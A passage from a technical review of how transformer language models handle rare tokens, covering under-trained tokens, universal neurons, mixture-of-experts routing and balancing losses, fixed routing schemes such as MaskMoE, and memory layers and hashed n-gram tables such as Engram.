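| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 | 999 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX's, built from the same text as the model | 14 | 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 | 993 |

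Pythia and OLMo have almost the same vocabulary, but OLMo has more than 12 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. The main difference between the models is probably how closely the tokeniser's training text matches the model's. In the models Land and Bartolo tested, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. Checking only the 2% of tokens ranked most suspicious missed few of them. In OLMo, that check found 175 failures, compared with 191 when they tested nearly every token.

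Newer models still contain such tokens, though recent counts are less certain. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) scanned the weights of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and flagged 9,819 tokens, or 4.88% of the vocabulary, as possible cases. The scan flagged every token more than two standard deviations below the average score, a cutoff that would pick out about 2.3% of any vocabulary with normally distributed scores. The lowest-scoring entries were reserved slots that stand for no text.

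Under-trained tokens also tend to cluster, as we would expect if their rows had received the same updates and little else. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) used this clustering to find them with 73% fewer queries than an exhaustive search.

These tokens have as many parameters of their own as any other token, but the model still can't use them, so a reserved row is not enough to create specialised capacity. Pythia has few such tokens, which suggests that most of the rare tokens in the plateau studies had usable rows.

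### Do the same neurons appear in other models?

If the design and the data reliably produce neurons for rare tokens, similar neurons should appear in each new training run. Since a neuron's position is arbitrary, researchers match neurons across runs by their activity.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this for GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. They used five versions of each, with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. For each neuron $i$ in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activation correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. Among tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

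$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big).$$

$M$ is the set of other versions and $\rho$ is the correlation. The baseline $\bar\rho$ is computed with the neurons in each layer of the other version replaced by random mixtures of those neurons. A neuron counted as universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium met this standard, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.2% in GPT-2 Small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. The plateau also covers around 1% of neurons, but this similarity does not establish a connection, because universal neurons occur throughout the network and Gurnee and colleagues did not measure their influence on rare tokens.

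The most common kind of universal neuron responds to one word or part of a word and appears mostly in the first two layers. Gurnee and colleagues interpret these neurons as an "extended" embedding that stores information about a token that doesn't fit in its row of the embedding matrix. They resemble the token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in OPT. In all five versions of GPT-2 Medium, many neurons in the late layers promote a set of related tokens, but near the output there is a sudden shift to neurons that suppress such sets. Pythia models, which don't tie their input and output embedding matrices, showed largely the same pattern, so tying can't be the reason for it.

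Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched neurons between Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart in the other model. This rule is less strict than a correlation cut-off of 0.5 because it sets no minimum correlation. The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many matches, so a smaller share of its neurons would have a match.

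Their explanation gives model size, which is part of the design, a role in how rare patterns are handled. Suppose the importance of the $r$-th most useful pattern falls as $r^{-\beta}$, and a model with $N$ neurons has a limited capacity for keeping patterns separate. In their model, the number of patterns with a neuron largely to themselves then grows as

$$R(N)\propto N^{1/\beta}, \qquad \beta>1 .$$

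In this theory, a larger network gives more patterns their own neurons, while less important patterns still share neurons. Consistent with this, matched neurons in larger Pythia models responded more often to code and mathematics, although all sizes were trained on the same data. However, a pattern's importance in the theory also depends on how much it improves predictions, and a domain such as code is not a rare token.

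### What recurrence says about origin

A neuron that recurs across seeds does not depend on one particular set of starting weights for its role. But Gurnee and colleagues kept the architecture and the data fixed across seeds, so either could be responsible. Matches between model families are more informative because the models differ in their tokenisers, training data and some design details. They still share the basic transformer, including MLPs that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. That feature may be why patterns line up with single neurons instead of arbitrary mixtures of them.

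The design alone does not create the matches. When Dravid and colleagues applied the same procedure to networks with random weights, they found very few matches, and the number did not increase systematically with network size. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and reports that universal neurons appeared early and increased in number, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of them were still universal at the next stage. A neuron can therefore be predictable even though it emerges during training.

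Models can also reach a similar structure in different ways. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds of a small model and found much the same large-scale organisation in each, but a group of spacing-related tokens separated from the rest during training in only two of them.

Finding a plateau in several models shows only that influence is similarly unequal among their neurons. Nobody has yet matched the plateau neurons across seeds. If all five of Gurnee's versions of GPT-2 Small had a plateau, but the plateau neurons in one version had no counterparts in the others, we could predict that a few neurons would dominate but not what each would do. A lack of matching neurons would not show that a capacity is accidental, since two models could store the same information in different mixtures of neurons.

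## Do modules that are built in specialise in rare tokens?

An ordinary transformer has no neurons set aside for rare tokens, but a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is built with separate MLPs, called experts. If a modular design were enough to produce a rare-token module, we would expect MoE models to have one. Researchers have found experts that specialise in particular tokens, scripts and subjects, but apparently none that specialise in rare tokens in general.

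### How a router selects experts

In a layer with $N$ experts, $E_1$ to $E_N$, the router multiplies the vector $x$ at each position by a learned matrix $W_r$ to get one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities $g_i$. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their weighted outputs:

$$g=\mathrm{softmax}(W_r\,x), \qquad y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} g_i\,E_i(x).$$

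Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If $k$ is 2, the output is $0.64\,E_1(x)+0.24\,E_2(x)$, and the other two experts are not run. Some models rescale the two weights so that they add to one.

Some designs also have a shared expert that processes every token, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains. All tokens use the same attention heads too, so an MoE model is modular only in its MLPs.

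The router's only input is the vector at the current position. In early layers, this vector mostly reflects the current input token, and in later layers it also reflects the model's developing prediction of the next token. An expert could therefore specialise in processing rare input tokens or in predicting rare tokens. The plateau neurons influence the prediction of rare tokens, so an expert that specialises in predicting them would resemble these neurons more closely.

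### How far can balancing let one expert specialise?

The routing formula does not make the router use all the experts. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) compares a model trained with a penalty for uneven routing to one trained without it. Without the penalty, the router in the first layer sent every token to a single expert at first. It later began to use a second, but the rest stayed almost unused, and the model performed worse.

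The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}}=N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i .$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability it gives that expert. With one expert per token, the loss is 1 if routing is perfectly even and $N$ if every token goes to the same expert with certainty. Developers commonly multiply this loss by 0.01 and add it to the ordinary training loss.

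Load balancing makes it harder to reserve an expert for a rare class. Suppose a layer has four experts, each token uses one, and rare tokens make up 2% of the text. If the load is even, each expert processes 25% of the tokens. An expert that takes all the rare tokens must also take common tokens amounting to 23% of the text, so 92% of the tokens it processes are common.

More generally, each expert processes a share $k/N$ of the tokens under even routing, so a class of tokens that makes up a smaller share $\rho$ of the text can fill at most $\rho N/k$ of one expert's load. The main model in *OLMoE* uses 8 of 64 experts per layer for each token, so each expert would process 12.5% of the tokens. The rarer half of the idealised vocabulary makes up about 6% of the text and could fill at most half of one expert's load. The rarest 15% of vocabulary entries could fill about 11%.

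The loss only discourages uneven routing, however. If the router in the four-expert example reserved one expert for rare tokens and split the rest evenly among the others, always with full confidence, the balancing loss would exceed its even-routing value by

$$\frac{(N\rho-1)^2}{N-1}=\frac{(4\times 0.02-1)^2}{3}\approx 0.28 .$$

With a weight of 0.01, this adds 0.0028 nats to the training loss. The reserved expert would still lower the total loss if it reduced the loss on rare tokens by more than 0.14 nats and left the loss on common tokens unchanged. In a layer that sends each token to one of 64 experts, leaving an expert idle would add only 0.00016 nats. The penalty is therefore good at preventing a collapse onto a few experts but too weak to rule out one lightly used rare-token expert. *OLMoE* also tested a design in which each expert selects a fixed number of tokens. This would strictly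 limit how unevenly the experts are used, but it performed worse.

Specialisation also depends on how much text the model must balance its experts over. *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) warns that strict balancing can spread text from one subject over all the experts and inhibit specialisation. Its model is therefore balanced over the whole training batch, so an expert can process much of the legal text in a batch if it processes less of everything else. The balancing losses that Muennighoff and colleagues report are consistent with this. By their formula, even routing with eight experts per token would give a loss of 8. Their model's loss was 9.09 on general web text but 13.85 on code.

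### What do experts learn?

*OpenMoE* (2024) examined which tokens went to each of the 32 experts in a model with 8 billion parameters. The router spread tokens from books, code and other sources fairly evenly over the experts, but it sent individual tokens such as "ed" and "an" to the same few experts in almost any context. Similar tokens also tended to go to the same expert. One expert's ten most frequent tokens included "have", "has" and "had", while another's included "can", "will" and "would".

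Muennighoff and colleagues measured this kind of specialisation as the share of a token's occurrences that the router sends to a given expert. In layer 7, the most specialised expert scored about 90% and received many Cyrillic and Devanagari letters. Other experts specialised in place names, religious words or days of the week.

Cyrillic letters are rare in the English web text used for this test, so this expert is the closest published example of a rare-token module. But it seems to specialise in scripts rather than rarity. The word piece "icillin" always went to an expert that also received "pills" and "mg", and "ijan" always went to one that received "Armenian" and "Iraq". If rarity determined the route, we would expect these pieces to go to the same expert as the Cyrillic letters. A score of 100% means only that all occurrences of a token went to one expert, which may also process other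 tokens.

Muennighoff and colleagues excluded any token with fewer than 10 occurrences in their sample, so the scores leave out the rarest tokens, which matter most here. If the sample contained a million tokens, the cut-off would be near rank 9,000 on the idealised Zipf curve, which would exclude most of the vocabulary. Scores just above the cut-off are also imprecise, because a token that goes to one expert 75% of the time has a 6% chance of going there all ten times in a sample of ten occurrences.

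In later layers of the same model, routing depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the one it has just read. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also found that experts in late layers promote narrow sets of words. For example, an expert might help close brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, whatever the document is about. These experts could help predict particular rare tokens, but the specialisation scores don't separate rare tokens from common ones.

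Separate experts need not differ much. Muennighoff and colleagues found that Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from Mistral AI, routed tokens almost evenly among its experts for every kind of text they tested.

| Model | Experts per layer | Routing by token | Routing by source of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMoE-8B | 32 | Strong | Weak |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64, 8 active | Strong, especially in later layers | Strong for scientific papers and code, weak for general web text |
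| Mixtral 8x7B | 8, 2 active | Weak | Weak |

More recent studies describe experts by the type of token they receive. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that one expert received 78% of code tokens and another received 71% of proper nouns, while function words were spread more widely. Many names are rare, but "London" is not, so an expert for proper nouns is not necessarily an expert for rare tokens. *Self-Routing* (2026) lists the 20 tokens that each expert receives most often and finds groups such as punctuation, numbers and function words. A rare token can hardly ever appear in such a list, even if one expert receives every occurrence of it.

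Routing statistics provide some of the information that an intervention test for specialisation would. They show which tokens don't use an expert, and removing that expert can't directly change the layer's output for those tokens. But they don't show how much the model's predictions would suffer for the tokens that do use it, because another expert might do the same job. To find that out, researchers have to remove the expert and measure the loss.

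### Does routing depend on how rare a token is?

A few studies break routing down by token frequency, but they mostly measure how many experts a token uses, not whether rare tokens share an expert. *ReMoE* (2024) replaces the fixed top-$k$ choice with a rule that lets the number of active experts vary. In a model with 182 million parameters and eight experts per layer, rare tokens such as "©" and "OTAL" tended to use more experts than common ones such as "the". *ProbMoE* (2026) reports the same trend over 656,000 tokens. The number of experts changed gradually with frequency, with no threshold that set rare tokens apart.

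Rare tokens draw on more of the shared experts, which is nearly the opposite of having a dedicated module. *ProbMoE* is designed to use more experts when the router is uncertain, so the extra experts may reflect that uncertainty rather than a need for more capacity. To know whether they help, we would need to limit rare tokens to fewer experts and measure the loss on those tokens.

*LD-MoLE* (2025) found a similar trend among small add-on experts used to adapt an existing model, but its plot covers only the 200 most common tokens. These make up about half of all text on the idealised Zipf curve, so even the "rarer" tokens in the plot are common by the standards of the plateau studies.

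Results in *MoEUT* (2024) also suggest that frequency affects which experts a token uses. In a model that applies the same experts at several depths, common tokens used much the same experts at each depth, while rarer tokens used more depth-specific ones. Small samples alone could produce this pattern. If routing were random, a token seen only a few times would use different experts at each depth, while one seen thousands of times would use nearly all the experts at every depth.

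*Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) ranked OLMoE's experts by the size of their largest neuron's input weights. The three experts with the largest weights responded to words such as "the" and "this", and the three with the smallest responded to "Ireland" and word pieces such as "ach" and "ell". This would fit the effect of weight decay, which shrinks weights and is offset less often by rare tokens. But the paper shows example tokens rather than frequency counts, and "ell" may occur in many common words.

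### Fixing the route in advance

A designer can also fix each token's expert before training. Roller and colleagues did this in 2021 with Hash Layers, which use a random function to assign every token in the vocabulary to an expert. Each token then goes to the same expert in every context. This is the clearest example of modular specialisation built into the architecture.

A Hash Layer still doesn't create a rare-token expert. With 64 experts and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each expert is assigned about 500 of those tokens, chosen without regard to frequency. A rare token has a guaranteed route, but it shares its expert with common tokens. The layer also selects the expert based on the token the model has just read, so when the model is about to predict "quokka", the route depends on the word before it.

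Su, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MaskMoE*, combined fixed and learned routing. They argue that learned routing scatters a rare token's occurrences over many experts, so none of them gets enough practice on it. Common tokens have enough occurrences to train several experts and may need them to represent different meanings. Su and colleagues therefore added a mask $m^t$ to the router's scores for each token $t$:

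$$g=\mathrm{softmax}(W_r\,x+m^t).$$

The mask is 0 for experts the token may use and $-\infty$ for all others, so the others have a probability of zero. Su and colleagues chose the permitted experts at random before training, usually eight for each frequent token and one for each infrequent token.

They trained models with one MoE layer of 64 experts on 100 billion tokens and compared their perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

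| Experts each frequent token may use | Experts each infrequent token may use | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 (ordinary learned routing) | 6.618 |
| 64 | 1 | 6.549 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.566 |
| 8 | 1 | 6.506 |
| 1 | 1 (Hash Layer) | 6.558 |

Restricting only the infrequent tokens lowered perplexity from 6.618 to 6.549, which is a drop of about 0.01 nats in average loss. But "infrequent" is a broad category here. Su and colleagues counted as frequent only the most common tokens that together make up 40% of the text, and classed all others as infrequent. On an idealised Zipf curve for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, only about the top 45 would count as frequent.

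Su and colleagues don't report the loss for rare tokens separately, but they did move the boundary between frequent and infrequent tokens. The differences between those runs show what happens to the overall loss when the tokens in each fifth of the text go from eight permitted experts to one:

| Fifth of the text | Approximate ranks on the Zipf curve | Change in overall loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
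| Rarest tokens | 3,600–32,000 | −0.0041 |
| Second rarest | 400–3,600 | −0.0032 |
| Middle | 45–400 | −0.0018 |
| Second most common | 5–45 | +0.0018 |
| Most common tokens | 1–5 | +0.0061 |

A fixed route helps less as tokens become more common, and eventually it increases the loss. This is the best evidence in these studies that rare tokens gain from an architectural routing rule. The effects are small, though, and Su and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The loss is also measured over all text, so restricting one group of tokens could reduce it by improving predictions elsewhere.

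The advantage of fixed routing was clearer with more experts. When Su and colleagues doubled the number of experts from 64 to 128, perplexity rose under ordinary learned routing but continued to fall with Hash Layers and MaskMoE. But in deeper models with 12 MoE layers, Hash Layers were only slightly better than learned routing, with a perplexity of 6.16 against 6.18.

The argument about scattered training also depends on how stable learned routes are. *OpenMoE* found that a token's preferred experts hardly changed between checkpoints, even after the developers reduced the share of code and changed the training objective. Its first saved checkpoint came after 200 billion tokens, so the paper can't show how early the routes settled. Muennighoff and colleagues saved earlier checkpoints and found that after 20 billion tokens, up to about 60% of the expert choices already matched those at the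 end of training, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

Routing therefore settles long before the plateau appears, and probably before the model has learned many rare tokens. The router may assign a rare token to an expert before the model has learned much about how to use that token. But common tokens dominate the 60% average, so rare tokens' routes could settle later.

### When do built-in modules take on different jobs?

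*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) tests whether learned routing finds a useful division of labour. It mixes text from clearly separate domains, so that a good division is known in advance, and compares learned routers with a reference router. The reference router assigns experts by domain, except for tokens that occur in every domain, which are treated differently. It outperformed all the learned routers tested. Even when the data have an obvious structure, training may therefore not find the best way to divide work among separate modules, though the modules can still be useful. The domains differ in subject rather than token frequency, so the result doesn't show that a rare-token expert would help.

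The experts' starting weights may also matter. Both *OpenMoE* and *OLMoE* suggest that Mixtral's experts may be so similar because its developers made them by copying the MLPs of an ordinary model, a method called upcycling. Identical copies can diverge only if the router sends them different tokens or gives their outputs different weights. In a comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, a model trained from scratch matched the performance of an upcycled one after about 500 billion tokens and then surpassed it. This is consistent with copied experts having less room to specialise, but the comparison did not measure specialisation.

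The type of router also makes some difference. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compared two routers in models with 256 experts. It measured how widely each expert's tokens were spread over the vocabulary, with lower scores meaning more specialisation. The cosine router scored 0.330 and the standard router 0.366. *EMO* (2026) instead keeps the architecture the same and changes the training objective to encourage modularity. This kind of comparison can show how much specialisation comes from training once the modules are in place.

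An expert that receives a distinctive set of tokens may not have a distinctive skill. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing reflects geometry and not necessarily domain expertise. The routing formula makes this plausible, because a router that multiplies $x$ by a matrix gives similar scores to similar vectors. The vocabulary rows of rare tokens often drift together in training, so a router might send many rare tokens to the same expert because their vectors are alike. A rare-token expert identified from routing statistics alone could be a by-product of this drift.

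### Is expert routing unnecessary for rare tokens?

Liu suggests that expert routing "may be unnecessary for rare token processing" because ordinary transformers already integrate their specialised neurons effectively. This is clearly right in the sense that GPT-2 and Pythia can predict rare tokens without experts. If the plateau neurons are real specialists, they also arose without a router.

But Liu tested only GPT-2 XL and Pythia, so his results can't show whether routing would improve the prediction of rare tokens. That would require comparing MoE models with ordinary ones, as Su and colleagues did for all tokens together. Their ordinary model had a perplexity of 6.95, and an MoE model that used the same number of parameters per token had 6.62. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the ordinary model answered 7.4% of questions correctly, the MoE model 10.0%, and one with 12 MoE layers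 13.5%.

These gains may come from the larger total number of parameters rather than from specialisation. The first MoE model had 1.3 billion parameters, while the ordinary one had 468 million. Developers use experts mainly because they let a model store more without doing more computation for each token. Rare tokens could benefit from this extra capacity even if they need no module of their own.

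Liu and colleagues contrast the distributed specialisation they report with "mixture-of-experts-style modularity". The contrast holds only if MoE models handle rare tokens in a separate module, and the models studied so far don't seem to. Their experts specialise by token, script or subject, and some of the models spread rare tokens over more experts than they do common tokens. The lack of a rare-token module therefore doesn't distinguish GPT-2 or Pythia from MoE models.

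Liu and colleagues also argue that dedicated routes for rare tokens would create computational bottlenecks. In MoE models, common tokens are more likely to cause them. *CRAFT* (2026) describes how unequal token frequencies overload some experts and leave others underused, so the processors running the busy experts delay the rest. An expert that handled only rare tokens would be underused, which would waste memory but wouldn't slow the other experts down.

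OLMoE would be a good model for a direct test because its developers released its weights, training data and intermediate checkpoints. Researchers could apply the plateau studies' ablation method to every neuron in the last layer's experts. If the neurons with the most influence on rare tokens were concentrated in a few experts, and those experts mattered less for equally difficult common tokens, the built-in modules would have specialised. If those neurons were scattered over all 64 experts, the specialisation would be distributed despite the modular architecture.

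## Does it help to build in memory for rare words and phrases?

A single vector, unlike an expert, is small enough to reserve for one rare word. Several groups have therefore added stores of millions of trainable vectors to transformers, and the model reads only a few of them for each token. Such a store could in principle give even an obscure phrase some capacity of its own. Models with a store often do better than models of similar size without one, but few of the studies checked whether rare words account for the improvement.

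### Looking up by meaning

A memory layer replaces the MLP in a block with a large set of learned keys and values. It compares a query $q$, which comes from the vector at the current position, with the keys and returns a weighted sum of the values whose keys match best. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, describe three steps:

$$I=\text{top-}k\,(Kq), \qquad s=\mathrm{softmax}(K_I\,q), \qquad y=\sum_{i\in I}s_i\,v_i .$$

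$K$ contains all the keys, $I$ lists the $k$ best matches, and $v_i$ is the value that belongs to key $i$.

An ordinary MLP works similarly, with each neuron's input weights as a key and its output weights as a value. But an MLP computes all of its few thousand neurons for every token, while a memory layer can hold millions of key-value pairs because it uses only the best matches. The designer builds in the slots for these pairs, and training determines what each slot stores.

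Comparing a query with a million keys would still be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) solved this by splitting the query in half and comparing each half with a separate short list of half-keys. Any half-key from the first list can pair with any from the second to form a full key, so with 1,024 half-keys in each list, 2,048 comparisons cover 1,048,576 full keys. A full key's score is the sum of its halves' scores, so the best full keys combine high-scoring halves. A 12-layer transformer with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer transformer without one and ran twice as fast. In the largest model that Berges and colleagues used for equal-size comparisons, a million values added about 2.1 billion parameters to a base of 1.3 billion, with almost no extra computation.

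### Looking up by wording

An n-gram table needs no search because it calculates the address from the last few tokens. This is useful for rare words that the tokeniser splits into common pieces, because the table can have a row for the sequence of pieces even though the vocabulary has no row for the whole word.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion different pairs, far too many for each to have its own row. Designers therefore use a hash function, which turns any sequence into a row number. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, a report from the Chinese company Meituan, use this one for pairs:

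$$\text{row}=(t_i+V_0\,t_{i-1}) \bmod V_2 .$$

Here $t_i$ is the current token's number, $t_{i-1}$ is the previous token's number, $V_0$ is the vocabulary size and $V_2$ is the number of rows.

Suppose the model has just read "quokka colony", where "quokka" is token 40,000 and "colony" is token 1,234. The pair's code is 40,000 × 50,000 + 1,234 = 2,000,001,234. Dividing this by 1,025,003, the number of rows, leaves a remainder of 220,381, so the model reads row 220,381.

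About 2,400 possible pairs share that row. Most of them never occur, but if one is a common phrase, it will dominate the row's training. Adding a second table with 1,025,009 rows solves the problem. "Quokka colony" goes in row 208,675 of that table, and no other pair shares both of its rows. To share both rows, two pairs would need codes at least a trillion apart, and the largest code is 2.5 billion.

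Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that collisions rose sharply when the number of rows was close to a multiple of the vocabulary size. For example, with exactly 1,000,000 rows, 20 times the vocabulary, "quokka colony" would share row 1,234 with every pair that ends in "colony" and starts with a token whose number is a multiple of 20.

Engram, a module from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, adds a check on whether the stored vector fits the context. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, placed it in layers 2 and 15 of a 30-layer model. At each of these layers, the model looks up its last two tokens in eight tables and its last three in another eight. It joins the 16 rows into one vector $e$ and compares this with the current vector $h$, which has $d$ entries:

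$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the retrieved information by $\alpha$. If another phrase has shaped the retrieved row, $\alpha$ can stay near 0. In the trained model, the gate opened at the end of both "Alexander the Great" and "By the way", so the model uses the memory for both rare and common fixed phrases.

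Engram's tables in the 27-billion-parameter model have 5.7 billion parameters. According to *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026), the module reads about 5 KB per token in each layer. If each parameter takes two bytes, the model uses roughly one table parameter in a million for each token. The addresses depend only on the text, so the system can fetch the rows from cheaper memory while the first layers are running. Cheng and colleagues found that even a table with 100 billion parameters slowed text generation by no more than 2.8%. Other large developers are also interested in this approach, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) examines hashed n-gram tables with a similar gate.

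### Rare rows get little practice

Giving a phrase its own row does not ensure that training will make the row useful. In *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models*, Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) counted how often training updated each row of an ordinary vocabulary table. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, 97.6% of the rows received more than 100 updates over 100 million tokens of text, but with a vocabulary of 2 million, only 7.3% did. As the vocabulary grew, their GPT-2 models first improved and then got worse.

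Their own method, SCONE, avoids this by training a second transformer to produce the vectors for phrases. After training, they store its output in a table and no longer need the second transformer. Each phrase has its own entry in the table, but the same weights produced all the entries, so a rare phrase can benefit from what those weights learned from common ones.

SCONE also leaves out the rarest phrases. Its table of 10 million phrases includes only those that occur at least 21,956 times in the training corpus. A table of a billion phrases lowers the cutoff to 70 occurrences but takes up 7.7 terabytes on disk.

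### Do the gains survive an equal budget?

Adding billions of parameters to a model should improve it almost regardless of where they are added. *NGM* (2026), which builds n-gram vectors from a model's existing embeddings without further training, argues that the gains from learned memories are tied to increased capacity. The fairest comparisons therefore give the baseline as many parameters as the model with the memory.

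| Memory | Baseline | What is equal | Result (memory against baseline) | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory layers, 1.3B base | MoE | Computation, roughly parameters | TriviaQA score of 42.9 against 31.5 | Factual questions, not split by rarity |
| SCONE, 589M | Ordinary model, 1,099M | Parameters during training, without the stored table | Similar or better perplexity | Average over text |
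| Engram-27B | MoE | Total and active parameters, training data | Loss of 1.622 against 1.634 | Averages over text and benchmarks |
| Meituan's n-gram tables | MoE | Total parameters | Lower loss, but only with many experts | Average over text |

The large gap for memory layers is probably partly due to a weak baseline. The MoE model had only four experts per layer, and the experts chose their tokens during training, a method that *OLMoE* found inferior. It scored lower on TriviaQA than the ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters (31.5 against 32.6), although it was almost three times as large. PEER, which selects from a very large number of tiny experts, scored 42.5, nearly as high as the memory layers. Having many small units to choose from may therefore matter more than whether those units are memory slots or experts.

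Berges and colleagues also tested memory layers in a model with 8 billion parameters. After a trillion tokens of training, the model with memory layers scored 68.2 on TriviaQA, compared with 63.6 for the baseline. But the memory layers added 64 billion parameters that the baseline lacked.

In a larger test, a 1-billion-parameter model using SCONE with a billion phrases had an average perplexity of 14.58, compared with 14.60 for an ordinary model with 1.9 billion parameters. The SCONE model needed half as much computation to generate text, but it required the second transformer during training and a very large table afterwards.

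Engram has the most closely matched comparison. Cheng and colleagues cut the number of selectable experts per layer from 72 to 55 and used the freed parameters for memory tables. In smaller models, they got the best results by moving 20–25% of the inactive parameters (those that a given token does not use) from experts to tables. In a model with 10 billion parameters, this reduced the loss from 1.725 to 1.711. Moving much more made the model worse. Liu, Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend using tables only when a model already has many experts, and for no more than half of its parameters.

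The Engram comparison changed the training setup as well as the architecture. Cheng and colleagues trained the backbone with Muon and a weight decay of 0.1, but trained the tables with Adam, a learning rate five times as high and no weight decay. Weight decay affects rare tokens most, so some of Engram's advantage could come from how the tables were trained. Training a version with weight decay on the tables would help test this.

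The stored vectors themselves appear to matter, not just the components around them. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) added to Engram a component that combines token embeddings. This component improved the model when used with Engram's table of stored vectors, but gave almost no advantage without it.

### Do rare words and facts benefit?

In most of these studies, the closest thing to a test of rare knowledge is a set of factual questions, many of which are about famous people and places. PopQA is a better test because it includes many questions about obscure subjects. Engram-27B scored 19.4% on it and the MoE baseline 19.2%, a difference that could easily be noise. A version with 12.8 billion more table parameters scored 21.2%, but there was no baseline of that size to compare it with. Cheng and colleagues did not break down the scores by how well known the subjects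 were.

The clearest result for rare tokens is in a paper from Apple, *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026). *TIDE* added eight tables to a model, each with a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and let every layer read a weighted mixture of them. After 200 billion training tokens, the model had a lower loss than an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model in all ten token-frequency groups, including the rarest. But the storage sizes in the paper imply that the tables added about 2.1 billion parameters, so the improvement could come from the model being three times the size rather than from giving tokens their own memory.

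Jaiswal and colleagues also argue that eight tables give rare tokens eight times as much gradient. But common tokens get eight times as much too, so a token that gets 10,000 times as much gradient as another when there is one table still does when there are eight.

Their second argument is stronger. In similar sentences, an ordinary model can have nearly identical internal vectors for two different words, such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen". If the vectors are a distance $\delta$ apart and the MLP can stretch distances by at most a factor of $L$, its outputs are at most $L\delta$ apart. If the correct outputs are a distance $C$ apart, at least one output must have an error of

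$$\frac{C-L\delta}{2}$$

or more. With $\delta=0.1$, $L=5$ and $C=2$, the error is at least 0.75. A table avoids this limit because it uses the token's number and not its vector. But in many of the examples the ordinary model separated the two words in its last few layers, so the problem need not affect the final prediction.

All the token and n-gram tables select a row using text the model has already read, so the row for "quokka colony" helps predict what follows the phrase, not the phrase itself. To help predict a rare token, a table needs a row for the words that lead up to it. *The COUNT* (2026) builds such a table from counts, with no learned parameters. For each stored phrase, it keeps only the most frequent next tokens and adds a weighted sum of their unembedding rows to the model's input. The table can include a token that is rare overall if it is among the most common continuations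 of a stored phrase, but omits it after phrases it rarely follows.

### What the rest of the network does with a memory

Engram also improved reasoning, which does not seem to depend on rare phrases. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the score rose from 50.9 to 55.9, a larger gain than on TriviaQA or PopQA. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the tables doing work that the early layers would otherwise have to do. In an example they cite, an ordinary model took about six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales". Its internal vector first represented only Wales, then a royal title, and finally Diana. With Engram, the vectors in layer 5 were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the baseline.

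The tables may also free attention heads to attend to text further back. Engram-27B scored 97.0 on a test of finding several facts hidden in a long text, while the baseline scored 84.2. The two models had the same pre-training loss, and both had extra training on long documents before the test.

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in the trained model, it kept 29% of its TriviaQA score but 93% of its score on C3, a reading test. The model therefore relied on the tables for facts. They caution that the model had never trained without the tables, so the sudden change may have caused some of the drop.

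Memory can't do everything that neurons do. Berges and colleagues replaced MLPs with layers that all read from one shared memory. Replacing three MLPs instead of one reduced the average loss from 2.11 to 2.06, but replacing six brought it back to 2.11.

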